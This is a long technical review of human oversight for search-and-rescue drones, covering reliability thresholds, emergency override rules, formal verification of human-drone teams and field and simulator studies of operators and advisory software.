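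*Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for planning paths that keep information secret from an observer. In its example, a robot can go to any of three targets while an observer follows its position and knows how it can move. One path reveals the destination two steps before arrival, while another leaves two targets possible until the robot arrives. The planner proposes a path, searches for another possible path that would break the secrecy condition, adds any it finds to a list and plans again. It stops when it finds no more such paths or when no plan can satisfy the condition.

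This suits a delivery to a walker whose position the crew already knows. It suits a search less well, because the drone discovers its destination during the flight. A detour would also delay the delivery, so a crew should use one only when someone has a reason to hide.

Showing outsiders less is often the easier step. Tucson lets anyone look up its drone flights online, which helps residents check on the police. But if a city's website showed a drone's track live, it could lead a stranger to a missing person. Publishing the track after the search would avoid this, though someone could still watch the sky or receive the position that many drones broadcast by radio.

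### Belief, reliance and the feeling of trust

An operator who says "I trust the drone" may mean that they believe it can search the gully, have decided to rely on it, or feel comfortable with it. The belief is one of the preconditions for S-Delegate. The decision is an act, such as sending the ground team elsewhere because the drone is covering the gully. The feeling affects how closely the operator watches the screen.

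Believing that a drone is capable, relying on it and feeling comfortable with it don't always go together. An operator may believe that the drone can do the job but send the ground team because the team is already nearby. Another may doubt the drone but rely on it because nobody else can reach the gully before dark. A third may feel uneasy about a drone with an excellent record after seeing it clip a branch.

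A service can write conditions for the belief by specifying what evidence must support it, and for the decision by specifying when an operator may rely on the drone. It can't write such conditions for the feeling, though a questionnaire or a count of how often the operator looks at the video would give some indication of it. A rule that "the operator must feel confident" would mostly teach operators to report confidence whether or not they feel it.

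The service wants calibrated trust, meaning confidence that matches the drone's actual reliability. It could show the drone's record next to the request for approval. Tests with real crews are needed to find out whether the record changes how operators behave.

### Eighteen successes in twenty trials

In S-Delegate, the operator either believes that the drone can do the task or doesn't, but evidence comes in degrees. Suppose the service hides a dummy in each of 20 gullies. The drone accepts every search and finds 18 of the dummies within the agreed limits. Its estimated success rate is 18/20 = 0.90, so if the service requires at least 0.85, the drone seems to pass.

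But 20 trials is a small number, and the drone may have been lucky. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 18 or more successes is

190 p¹⁸ (1 − p)² + 20 p¹⁹ (1 − p) + p²⁰.

If the true rate p were about 0.72, a result at least this good would happen 5% of the time, and it would happen less often if p were lower. This makes 0.72 the one-sided 95% lower bound. The drone fails if the service applies its threshold of 0.85 to that bound.

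| Successes | Estimate | 95% lower bound | Estimate at least 0.85? | Bound at least 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | yes | no |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 | yes | yes |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 | yes | no |
| 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.86 | yes | yes |

A service that writes only "reliability ≥ 0.85" has therefore left out whether the threshold applies to the estimate or the lower bound, which decides the result. The lower bound is better when the commander will treat the gully as empty if the drone finds nobody. A drone that misses one dummy in four would still find 18 or more out of 20 about 9% of the time, which is a large risk to take with a life. The estimate is more useful when the operator has to choose between two drones, because the operator then only needs to know which is likely to do better.

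A success rate, like secrecy, is a property of all a drone's flights taken together. Clarkson and Schneider make this point about a system's average response time over all its runs. A single search, whether it succeeds or fails, doesn't show whether a drone meets the 0.85 threshold.

**The trials may not resemble tonight's search.** Suppose the drone found the dummy in all 15 daylight trials but in only three of the five night trials. The overall success rate of 0.90 is correct, but it mostly reflects daylight performance. For a night search, the relevant estimate is 0.60, with a lower bound of 0.19.

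The service could count only trials with similar light, terrain and weather. That makes the evidence more relevant but leaves fewer trials, so the lower bound falls. No formula removes this trade-off. The display should at least show how many of the trials resembled the current search, and someone who knows the mountains should decide which differences matter.

**The threshold contains a value judgement.** Suppose a success is worth b and a failure costs h, both compared with not using the drone at all. Relying on the drone is worthwhile on average if

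p × b > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (b + h).

A threshold of 0.85 implies that a failure is nearly six times as bad as a success is good. That may be reasonable if missing a walker would lead the commander to call off the ground search. If the ground team will search the gully anyway and a failure only wastes a battery, h might be a fifth of b. The threshold would then be about 0.17, so even an unreliable drone would be worth sending.

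The same drone doing the same search can therefore need different thresholds, depending on what the commander will do with the result. The operating organisation, not an engineer alone, should choose the thresholds, write down its reasons and let crews challenge them. People can then see what they are disagreeing about, even though the thresholds still aren't objective.

### When the rules lock out a rescuer

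Strict authentication can also do harm. Suppose the operator falls and breaks an ankle while a drone is carrying a radio to the walker. The observer picks up the controls but has no authority to fly, so the drone rejects every command, as its security rules require, and the walker doesn't get the radio. The drone could also reject commands from an experienced pilot from a neighbouring team if nobody loaded that pilot's key before take-off and the valley has no phone coverage.

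Better preparation would prevent many of these cases. The service can name a deputy for every role and load the keys of neighbouring teams in advance. For the rest, it needs an emergency override, which gives a person limited control that they wouldn't normally have. Hospitals use a similar arrangement, often called "break-glass" access, to let staff open a patient's records in an emergency. For the drone, the rule might be

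G (override(person, command) → identified(person) and emergency-command(command) and recorded(person, command, reason)).

The emergency commands might include holding still, descending, turning the camera, flying home and continuing a task that the drone has already accepted. The observer could then let the drone finish its flight to the walker, but a second person would still have to confirm before it released the radio. The override shouldn't let anyone reduce the drone's required distance from the helicopter. It should alert the incident commander immediately and expire after, say, 15 minutes unless the commander extends it.

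The record needs the same details as one for a relaxed safety limit, plus the rule that would normally have blocked each command. A short spoken reason would do, since nobody should have to type a paragraph during an urgent rescue.

The serious objection to an override is that an attacker could use it too. A record of its use may deter a colleague who would have to explain it, but not a stranger with a stolen key. The service therefore has to choose the emergency commands based on what a stranger could do with them. Somebody could use even "descend" to end the search, but a helicopter crew may need both drones out of the way within seconds. A reasonable compromise is to accept "descend" from any crew registered at the incident, but not from an unknown sender.

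Reliability thresholds also need an override. If nobody can reach the gully before morning, the commander may reasonably send a drone with a lower bound of 0.72, or even the one that found only three of five dummies at night. The record should then include the drone's figures and the available alternatives. If the drone finds nobody, the gully should stay on the ground team's list, because accepting a low figure to get a search started doesn't justify treating the gully as empty.

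The service should also count how often crews use the override. If they need it in a third of searches, the list of authorised people is probably too short or the thresholds are too high. If the service left those rules unchanged, crews would come to treat the override as the normal way to fly.

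## Verifying the drone and the operator together

A drone that obeys its rules and an operator who follows the procedure can still fail as a pair. Suppose a helicopter comes in low and the operator selects drone 1 on the screen to make it descend. Just before the operator presses the descend button, an alert from drone 2 switches the screen to that drone, so drone 2 descends instead. Testing the drones, the screen and the operator separately would probably miss this failure, because it depends on the order in which they act.

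To find such failures before a flight, engineers can build formal models of the human, the interface and the drone, let them run together and check the combination against a stated property:

human ∥ interface ∥ drone ⊨ property.

The symbol ∥ means that the models run at the same time and exchange messages, and ⊨ means that the property holds in every possible run. A model checker examines all the runs automatically. If a run breaks the property, the checker reports it as a counterexample, which lists the events that led to the failure. In the helicopter case, the property might be that "descend" always reaches the drone the operator last selected. The counterexample would list the selection, the alert and the button press. By contrast, the solver that checks a mission's constraints looks for one schedule that satisfies them.

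### A search that must start within ten minutes

In *Verification of a Search-and-Rescue Drone With Humans in the Loop*, Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a drone based on the practice of mountain-rescue teams in the Brecon Beacons, Wales. The pilot flies the drone by hand or watches it fly a search pattern, while an observer watches the video and tells the pilot when to stop. They checked whether the drone begins searching within ten minutes of being turned on.

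The work started from a task analysis, which breaks the team's job into tasks and subtasks, from the first report of a missing person until the team finds them. It also gives minimum and maximum times for tasks.

From this the researchers drew sequence diagrams. Each participant has a vertical line, time runs down the page, and an arrow between two lines is a message. There are five lines: the pilot, the observer, the handheld controller, the drone, and a "world" line for anything outside the system, such as separate flight control software. A message takes no time unless a wait follows it. After the arrow for turning on the handheld controller, for example, the pilot's line has

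wait([90, 150]),

so the pilot may take anything from 90 to 150 time units over this step. When the pilot judges whether the controls respond, the answer may be yes or no, and what happens next depends on it. A loop can have an upper limit, such as ten rounds of an area search, which helps to keep the model small enough to check.

Hendry and colleagues chose diagrams after interviewing 14 professionals who work on robots in industries such as defence, nuclear power and car making. Some of their companies ignored human behaviour during design, while others had a full procedure for it. The diagrams therefore had to make sense to people with very different training.

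A separate model describes how the drone's software reacts to each input. For instance, pressing the record button starts the video only if the drone and its controllers are on. The researchers expressed both models in CSP, a mathematical language for processes that run at the same time and exchange messages. A tool generated the CSP for the software model, but the researchers wrote the CSP for the sequence diagram by hand and planned to automate this step.

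They then combined the two into one process and wrote the property as another. The property process allows any events after the drone is switched on, but it doesn't let more than 600 seconds pass before the search begins. The checker tests whether

traces(system) ⊆ traces(property),

which means that every sequence of events the system can produce is one that the property allows.

The property holds with a limit of 600 seconds but fails with a limit of 300. In the counterexample, the time runs out when the pilot is 74 seconds into testing the controls, so a team that needed to start within five minutes would look first at that test and the steps before it. The longest possible start-up time is therefore between 300 and 600 seconds, and five more checks, each halving that range, would narrow it to within ten seconds.

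The checker is useful when the pilot, the observer and the software act at the same time and the procedure branches. If one person did one thing after another, adding up the longest time each step could take would give the same answer.

The proof has two weaknesses. People translated the human half by hand, and it was already the less certain half, so a translation error could produce a correct proof about the wrong procedure. The property also starts timing only when the drone is switched on, after the crew has prepared a plan for the ground searchers and turned on the controller. A crew could spend half an hour on those two steps and still satisfy it.

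### How often the operator must check the battery

A model checker can also help set a rule for the operator. In *Checking formal verification models for human-automation interaction*, Van Paassen, Bolton and Jiménez (2014) modelled one person supervising a surveillance drone from a ground station. The operator launches the drone only if its battery is at 12.0 volts or more, checks the battery about every 90 seconds during the flight, and orders the drone home when the battery drops below 10.2 volts.

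Under these rules, the checker proved that the drone always lands at its landing site. When the researchers lengthened either the time between battery checks or the time taken to approach and land, the checker found a run in which the drone came down somewhere else. A rescue service could try different intervals to find the longest safe one and write it into the crew's procedure.

The proof depends on a fictional button, like the one that stops a train if the driver lets go. The researchers added it because nothing in the original model made the operator check the battery while busy with other tasks. When a battery check is overdue, the modelled drone stops moving and using power until the operator checks. A real drone would keep flying and draining its battery, so the proof covers only operators who never miss a check.

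To test the rest of the model, van Paassen and colleagues replayed the checker's runs on the actual ground station with a simulated drone. The replays matched the checker's runs well, but the checker didn't easily produce runs varied enough to test the match thoroughly.

### Modelling a whole search crew

The Brecon Beacons model includes two people. Gledhill, Mercer and Goodrich (2013), in *Modeling UASs for Role Fusion and Human Machine Interface Optimization*, modelled a three-person crew at Brigham Young University in Utah to find out which jobs one person could combine. Their model includes a mission manager, a drone operator and a video operator, along with the crew's two screens, the drone and the wider search organisation.

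The drone and each operator are modeled as state machines. A state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state when it receives an input. The video operator, for example, may be idle, watching normally, watching a closer pass or talking to someone. Conversations follow a protocol in which one person signals for attention and can speak only after the other acknowledges. The researchers also marked situations that should never occur, such as a crash or an order to take off when the drone is already in the air.

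The uncertainty is in the timing. The model has 69 tasks and events of variable length, and landing alone can take from 60 to 1,800 time units. Trying every length would take far too long, so the researchers tried only a few values for each:

| Durations tried | States examined |
|---|---|
| Longest only | 16 |
| Shortest only | 124 |
| Shortest and longest | 3,911 |
| Shortest, average and longest | 51,344 |

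When the researchers mixed the shortest and longest durations, they found a run that never ended, because the conversation protocol worked only if certain delays were compatible. After they corrected the protocol, the run ended for every combination they tried, and the largest check took under a minute.

That is good evidence that the original protocol was faulty, but weaker evidence that the new one is sound. A fault that appears only when a landing takes 400 time units could escape all four checks, because 400 is neither an extreme nor the average. Gledhill and colleagues also say that the checking doesn't prove that the model is correct or that it is the intended one.

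Some of the most useful findings came from building the model, before anyone checked it. While the video operator marks something suspicious on the screen, the video keeps running, so the missing person could pass by unseen. If the operator pauses the video instead, the drone gets further ahead and has to fly back for a closer look. Field trials hadn't revealed this problem because several people watched several feeds, and a small rescue team doesn't have enough people to do that. The crew also needed a list of requests for closer passes and a way to resume the flight plan afterwards. Both problems had occurred in the field trials, but nobody had written them down.

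Moore, Ivie and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Human Workload in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, added workload measures to a model of the same crew. The measures cover how many signals reach a person through the same sense at once, how many choices the person has, and how long and frequent the tasks are. In one uneventful run, the video operator finds the target, and workload rises sharply when the operators and their screens start exchanging information constantly. In another run, the battery fails suddenly and the drone crashes because the operator can't react in time.

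These results match what the researchers expected, except for one peak that led them to an error in the simulator. But the measures had no units, and no one had compared them with the workload of real people, so the results can't yet show that one person could safely do two jobs.

### Dividing the proof between a pilot and an adviser

Instead of checking everything at once, engineers can give each part a contract. It states what the part may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. They prove the property from the contracts, and then prove separately that each part keeps its own:

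if the pilot keeps G₁, the software keeps G₂, and G₁ and G₂ together imply the property, then the property holds for the pilot and software together.

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, used this method for an air taxi with a software co-pilot. Tall buildings can make satellite positioning unreliable, so the software compares it with two other sensors. When the sensor in use seems wrong, the software warns the pilot and may recommend another. The pilot then agrees or disagrees.

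The team proved nine properties, including that the software keeps using the current sensor if the pilot disagrees with the warning. The pilot's contract requires an answer to every warning at the next time step. Nobody can prove that a pilot will keep such a contract. The researchers left late and missing answers to future work, although a busy pilot in a mountain search would probably answer some warnings late and miss others.

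They then translated the co-pilot software into a form that a model checker could examine. The whole process exposed nine errors. Five were in the software's design, two in the translation, one in the software's requirements and one in the expected behaviour of the pilot. One design error allowed the software to recommend switching to a sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable.

The contract also refers to a recommended sensor, but the software did not represent one, so the researchers proved the closest equivalent they could express. At one point, a wrongly declared variable caused the checker to report false properties as proved. Any team can help guard against such errors by regularly giving the checker a property that should fail and confirming that it does.

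### A robot that passed its proof and failed its trials

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) shows how inaccurately a proof can describe a system. The robot in the study hands an object to a person and lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking in the right direction, has a hand in place and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed.

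The first formal model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%, which met the requirement. A simulation gave 80%, mainly because the simulated robot often dropped the object, which could not happen in the formal model. The researchers then had ten volunteers do ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

They used the trials to correct both models. The simulation rose to 87.8%, and the formal model changed in stages:

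| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 100.0% |
| Measured sensor failures, with repeated readings allowed | 100.0% |
| One sensor reading per handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| Software crashes added | 88.0% |

The researchers added measured sensor failures to the model, but this made no visible difference until they also changed the model's structure, because in the earlier version a failed sensor could retry until it succeeded. The final figure is the product of the chances of avoiding each kind of failure: 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

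The corrected model agrees with the trials partly because most of its numbers came from them. The agreement suggests the researchers found the main causes of failure, but only new trials could test whether the model predicts anything. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. Even so, seven of the twelve failures happened because a volunteer pulled more gently than the sensor required, which the researchers hadn't allowed for.

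Simulation also exposed a crash in the robot's control software, which occurred once in 500 simulated handovers and was too rare for 100 trials to reveal reliably. Cross-checking these methods would suit a rescue drone well, because a formal model can cover every order of events, a simulator can include wind and slopes, and tests with a crew can show how people actually behave.

### Success estimates and plans during a mission

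An operator may also want to know in mid-flight whether the mission is still likely to succeed. In *Successful Swarms* (2023), Gu, Hunt and colleagues built a probabilistic model for a simulated fleet of delivery drones. It takes each drone's battery level, position and remaining tasks from the simulator and calculates

P(the fleet eventually completes every task).

For four drones and five nearby deliveries, an exact calculation took almost three days. Sampling many random runs of the model took less than a second and came within 2% of the exact answer. Before making a decision, such as adding a drone, the operator could also see how it would change the estimate.

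In this approach, the human uses the model's results but isn't part of the model. Gu and colleagues hadn't yet tested whether the figure leads operators to make better decisions. The figure also needs careful wording on the screen, since a delivery counts as successful even if the drone is lost on the way home, which would matter to a rescue crew with only two drones.

*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) uses similar models to plan work for people and robots together, with a vineyard in Portugal as its case. People pick the grapes, robots monitor the vines, and either can photograph leaves to identify the variety. Each task's cost and probability of success depend on who does it.

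The method first uses an ordinary planner, which ignores the risk that individual tasks will fail, to find a plan that completes all the work. It then builds a probabilistic model of that plan and searches for the best number of times to retry each task. For three tasks, two people and two robots, this reduced the model from 270 million states, which was too many for the researchers to check, to 398.

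The method may miss a better plan. In one small example, the planner gave the job to a robot, so the software never evaluated using a person, who was slightly more likely to succeed but more expensive. The verification and search took from under two minutes to nearly 15 minutes on four test problems. On others, with 10 to 13 tasks in random places, they typically took from over an hour to about four days. Fifteen minutes may be acceptable before a rescue mission, but it is too slow for many decisions during one.

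The method can adjust a plan when a worker gets tired. In a test scenario, a worker's chance of success at one task falls to 0.89, and the software replans the remaining work. When the required minimum then rises to 0.9, the software takes that task away from the worker. But the researchers entered the 0.89 by hand, and measuring fatigue as people work is still a future aim. The people in the model also carry out tasks and can't yet reject a plan, so the method barely addresses oversight.

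Mavridou and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy of teamwork requirements helps teams choose which properties to prove. Written requirements rarely mention overriding or shutting down the robot, so a team that formalizes only the written requirements may never check whether the operator can stop the drone. New tools that translate plain language into temporal logic could draft the missing properties, but a mistranslation could lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

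### What a model of a person leaves out

All of these proofs depend on how accurately the model describes the human operator, which engineers cannot check against code as they can with the drone. If a pilot with cold fingers takes 200 time units over a step that the model limits to 150, the proof no longer guarantees that the drone will start its search in time on that flight, although it may still do so.

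*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews which aspects of human behavior engineers can model, mainly in aviation. Timing is the easiest because engineers can give each step a shortest and longest duration. Task errors are also manageable if the model describes only observable behavior, such as the operator skipping or repeating a step.

Operator workload is hard to model because it has no agreed formal definition and the workload of two tasks together is rarely the sum of their separate workloads. Researchers therefore typically have to measure each combination of tasks separately. Too little work can also reduce performance, so a model that treats only high workload as dangerous would miss the risk from a bored operator.

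Modelling an operator's misjudgement requires modelling what the operator believes. Researchers have used a logic of knowledge and belief to reconstruct what the pilots of Air France Flight 447 believed shortly before it crashed into the Atlantic. But such logics usually assume that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Suppose an operator knows that a ridge blocks the radio link and that the drone is about to pass behind it. The logic implies that the operator also knows the link is about to fail, but a real operator may not realise this until the video freezes.

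Fatigue and misplaced trust are even harder to model. In Wang and Pinto's comparison of formal models, none of the 12 entries represents fatigue, boredom or trust. Five deal with time and three with beliefs, but none deals with both. A proof about an operator who gradually becomes less suspicious would need both.

Trust matters because the operator's behaviour changes with the quality of the drone. People tend to miss a larger share of an automatic system's failures when it fails less often. Suppose, for illustration, that detection software makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 searches and the operator catches 80% of them, so two get through. An update halves the mistakes to five, but the operator relaxes and catches only half. An average of 2.5 now get through, so the drone and operator together perform slightly worse with the better software. A model that assumed the operator's behaviour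 was fixed would have predicted an improvement.

Researchers can also model the operator's mind, including memory, attention and how they choose what to do next. Such a model can produce errors from their causes, so researchers don't have to add them by hand. But it takes much more work to build, and its size makes a formal proof harder.

### Ranges, deliberate errors and stated assumptions

Engineers can use a range of operator times, as Hendry and colleagues do, instead of predicting exactly what an operator will do. The proof then covers everyone from the quickest pilot in the range to the slowest. The range needs evidence, because times that a fresh crew achieved in daylight may be too short for the same crew at two in the morning. Widening the range makes the proof apply to more people, but it also makes the property more likely to fail. If it fails only for the slowest pilots, the service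 can simplify the step or allow more time for it.

Modellers can also add operator errors, such as skipping a step, repeating it or doing it late. The checker then searches for a run in which the error leads to harm. This deals with part of the problem of fatigue and trust, because modellers can include a missed alert and what the drone does next without having to explain why the operator missed it.

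However, the number of cases grows quickly with the number of errors considered. In a procedure with 20 steps and three possible errors at each, there are 60 ways to make one error, 1,710 ways to make two and 30,780 ways to make three. The analysis also has to limit how many errors the operator can make, because unlimited errors can defeat almost any system. A service might require that no single operator error can cause a death, and that no pair of errors can cause a load to fall on someone. But a tired operator's errors tend to cluster, so three missed alerts in a row may be much more likely than three independent errors would be.

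When the model can't rule out an error, engineers can state the assumption that it won't happen, such as "the operator answers a release request within 60 seconds". A runtime monitor can then check the assumption during the flight. If the operator doesn't answer in time, the drone follows its instruction for that case, which engineers can prove safe separately.

The interface can enforce other assumptions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest enabling the button for abandoning a landing only while the aircraft is landing. A rescue service could also add the fictional button from the battery proof to its real interface. The drone would then fly home unless the operator confirmed a battery check every 90 seconds.

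Operators may still confirm out of habit, and no monitor can check whether the operator believed the drone for a good reason. It would be better for the drone to check its own battery and turn back without being told, which removes the assumption about the operator. Decisions that require a person's judgement, such as whether a drop would endanger someone, still depend on that assumption, and only trials with crews can show how far to rely on it.

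### More drones and learned vision

Even a perfect model of the operator might be too large to check. Every extra participant multiplies the number of combined states, which engineers call state explosion. The delivery model by Gu and colleagues grew as follows for five nearby tasks:

| Drones | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 79,000 |
| 3 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 270 million |
| 5 | 12 billion |

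Each extra drone multiplied the number of states by between 44 and 72, and the exact check ran out of memory at five drones. An extra task for a single drone added only about 120 states. These figures don't include a human. An operator with ten possible states could make the model up to ten times larger, and an observer with ten states could make it up to ten times larger again.

For two drones and a small crew, an exact check may still be possible if the model leaves out enough detail. Larger teams require other methods, each with a drawback. Sampling gives an estimate but can miss a rare disaster. Contracts keep each proof small, but someone has to check that every part meets its contract. Planning first and checking afterwards leaves other plans unexamined. It makes sense to reserve the exact check for the few decisions that could kill someone, such as releasing a load or making way for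 a helicopter, and to use sampling to estimate how long the search will take.

Learned vision poses a different obstacle because a neural network that looks for people in thermal images has no exact specification. Nobody can define in logic what a person under a bush looks like from 60 metres up. Engineers can prove that the drone sends every detection to the observer, but not that the network will detect everyone.

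They can model the network in two ways. The cautious way is to assume it can be wrong at any time. The checker can then never prove that the drone finds the walker, but it can prove that the system handles mistakes sensibly. One useful property to prove would be that software alone never marks the gully as searched, whatever the network reports.

The other way is to give the network a measured failure rate, as Webster and colleagues did for the robot's sensors. This makes it possible to calculate a chance of success, but the rate applies only to conditions like those of the trials. The calculation also tends to assume that failures are independent. Suppose the network misses one person in ten and the observer misses one in five. If their misses are independent, they both miss 2% of people. But they are looking at the same pictures, and a person hidden from one is often hidden from the other.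 If the observer misses everyone the network misses, they both miss 10%. A second flight from a different angle would therefore probably improve the chance of finding the walker more than a second look at the same video.

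## Validation with real crews and real missions

A team has to watch observers at work to find out how often observers and the detection software miss the same people. A proof can't supply that figure because it rests on assumptions about the crew's behaviour. Validation therefore has to show that the service specified the right interaction and that real crews can oversee the drone when they are cold, tired and busy.

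The drone can pass verification by releasing a radio only after the operator confirms, even if that rule is wrong or operators don't follow it as intended. The observer watches the video and might be better placed to confirm. If the operator is the right person, they may still press "yes" at one in the morning without zooming in.

Finding people is also different from overseeing a drone. A test of oversight has to include some mistakes by the drone, because otherwise the operator has nothing to correct and the trial mostly measures the drone.

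### Four kinds of evidence

A service can build up evidence in stages, from the cheapest to the most realistic.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review: experienced crews go through the design | Missing roles, unrealistic steps, limits that rule out the job | How anyone behaves under pressure |
| Simulator: people supervise simulated drones | How people react to rare or dangerous events, many times over | Cold, noise, poor pictures, real consequences |
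| Field exercise: crews fly real drones and look for volunteers or dummies | Whether the whole chain works, from take-off to the commander's decision | Real fear and surprise, and most rare events |
| Real deployment | Whether the system helps in emergencies as they come | Often, what the crew missed |

The validation stages don't form a strict ranking, because a real search rarely reveals whether the drone missed someone in an area where it found nobody. In an exercise, the organiser knows where every volunteer was. The organiser can also plant a false alert, which would be unacceptable while someone's life depends on the search.

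Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, used this advantage on Učka, a mountain in Croatia. They gave 78 volunteers tasks that spread them evenly over the search area, and a drone chose its own route to look for them. Its software estimates how likely it is that someone remains undetected at each spot. If m₀ is the probability at the start and c is the coverage, which grows the longer and better the camera sees the spot, then

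m = m₀ e^(−c).

A coverage of 1 leaves 37% of the original probability, and a coverage of 2 leaves 14%. A commander could use this figure to decide whether to search a gully again, so it is worth checking against volunteers in known places. Dumenčić and colleagues report good agreement between the model and the search, but they tested only the software's estimate, not whether an operator would notice when it was wrong.

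### The CURSE exercise of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, Florida State University ran the Catastrophic Unmanned Remote Sensing Exercise (CURSE), which trained 23 drone teams from Florida and Missouri. The teams flew in their home areas, stitched their pictures into maps and sent them to a central cell in Tallahassee. Software called CLARKE labelled the buildings and roads by how damaged they looked. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed nine mapped missions in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*. The steps were much the same as in a search, although nobody was looking for a missing person. Software assessed the pictures, a person checked its assessments and a commander acted on the result.

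CLARKE reached an F1 score of 0.834 on buildings. With one label per building, the version of F1 used here equals the share of buildings labelled correctly. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so software that called every building undamaged could have scored as much as 0.90. The score is therefore weak evidence that CLARKE recognises damage. Manzini and colleagues point out the imbalance but still describe the building software as mature, a conclusion that has to rest mainly on their earlier work with real disaster imagery.

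CLARKE performed badly on roads. It labelled 35.3% of the 50.5 kilometres of road as damaged, against about 5% expected from looking at the pictures. On one mission it marked almost 80% of the road length as totally damaged. This happened mainly because the road lines in public maps didn't line up with the drone's pictures, so the software often classified the ground beside the road instead. Shadows and dark tar also caused errors.

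In the exercise's workflow, a data manager examines the results before emergency managers receive them. The data manager realigns the map and the pictures if needed and looks for signs that the software is working on terrain or damage unlike its training data. CLARKE had already done poorly in the mountains of Pennsylvania after Hurricane Debby. Manzini and colleagues insist that a casual glance isn't enough and that the data manager needs skill in machine learning. One reason is that the drone teams, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact. An emergency manager who sees a red road on the map can't tell that the line is in the wrong place. Manzini and colleagues also warn that distributing the results without this review could amount to negligent misrepresentation.

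The data manager in the exercise was one of the paper's authors, so the exercise doesn't show whether a county employee with a day's training would catch the same errors. A rescue service could test this by planting known errors in a set of maps and counting how many its own data managers correct.

The need for speed conflicts with having a trained person check the results. CLARKE took three and a half minutes on average to process a map, but uploading one took around an hour, even with the phone networks intact. Manzini and colleagues therefore want the software to run beside the drone teams. That would remove most of the delay, but the results would then appear far from the data manager, the only person trained to question them. A mountain crew that runs its software on a laptop at the launch point already works this way, so its observer has to do the data manager's job.

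### Software that proposes what to do

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues studied how people decide which drone goes where, a decision closer to the missing-walker search. Forty people worked in pairs with six simulated drones, one person planning and the other watching the cameras. In the manual version, the planner assigned every drone. In the mixed-initiative version, software proposed an allocation and the planner could change it. Every pair tried both versions, with and without three of the drones dropping out unexpectedly.

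| Average per run | Manual | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments made by hand, no drop-outs | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Assignments made by hand, with drop-outs | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Planner's reported workload, no drop-outs | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Planner's reported workload, with drop-outs | 31.0 | 29.9 |

The software saved a lot of clicking, but the pairs didn't find significantly more targets with it. While all six drones kept flying, planners reported a higher workload with the software's help than without it, probably because checking the software's plan also takes effort. One participant described watching the next allocation "from the corner of my eye". When drones dropped out, planners reported a lower workload with the software's help, though only by about one point. The case for mixed initiative therefore rests mostly on what happens when drones fail.

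The participants came from a university, and most studied computer science. Each run lasted at most ten minutes, and the targets appeared as blue icons, which are much easier to spot than a person under a bush. Even so, the people watching the cameras often complained of boredom and neglected the search for targets to help with the plan. A rescue team would want to know whether its own observer does the same after an hour.

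*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one person supervised six simulated drones searching a town for 20 minutes. Software called an advising agent suggested up to three next actions at a time, such as checking a particular alert or raising the confidence a detection needs before the drone stops. The researchers trained the agent on recordings of earlier participants and on simulated variations of those recordings. With its advice, operators found 20% more targets and the drones covered 26.2% more of the area, while reported workload stayed about the same.

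The result for area is strong. The result for targets is less certain, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Most participants were technology workers or computer science students who played video games, and they earned 15 cents per target found. Professional crews might gain less from the advice because they already know what to do next, or more because it matters more to them.

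### Accepting advice that is wrong

Participants followed most of the advising agent's suggestions. This was reasonable because most were good, but it doesn't show whether participants would have rejected a bad one. Ramchurn and colleagues cite older research suggesting that operators who don't understand an algorithm's limits tend to accept most of its suggestions, even wrong ones.

To measure over-reliance, a trial has to mix in wrong suggestions and record separately how often the operator accepts good and bad ones. Suppose one operator accepts 95% of the good suggestions and 90% of the bad ones, while another accepts 90% and 20%. If the software is usually right, both will find about the same number of people on an ordinary day, even though only the second operator catches most of its mistakes.

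Screen layout can also determine which advice operators notice. In an early version of their system, Barr and colleagues put the drones' alerts and the agent's messages in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the alerts and often missed important messages from the agent, a problem that checking the software against its specification would not have revealed. The researchers therefore merged the two lists and gave them different colours.

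### How many drones one person can supervise

Police in Scotland currently use at least two people for each drone, a pilot and an observer who keeps the aircraft in sight, according to *Deep reinforcement learning for time-critical wilderness search and rescue using drones*. At that ratio, the two drones looking for the missing walker would need at least four people, plus anyone assigned only to study the video. Barr and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which experienced operators coped with two drones but struggled with three when the control task was demanding.

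*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger numbers of drones. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, wore a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city with 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting its buildings. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening. Some questions were about the drones' safety, such as how many had stopped, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute.

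| Drones | Correctness on drone safety (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

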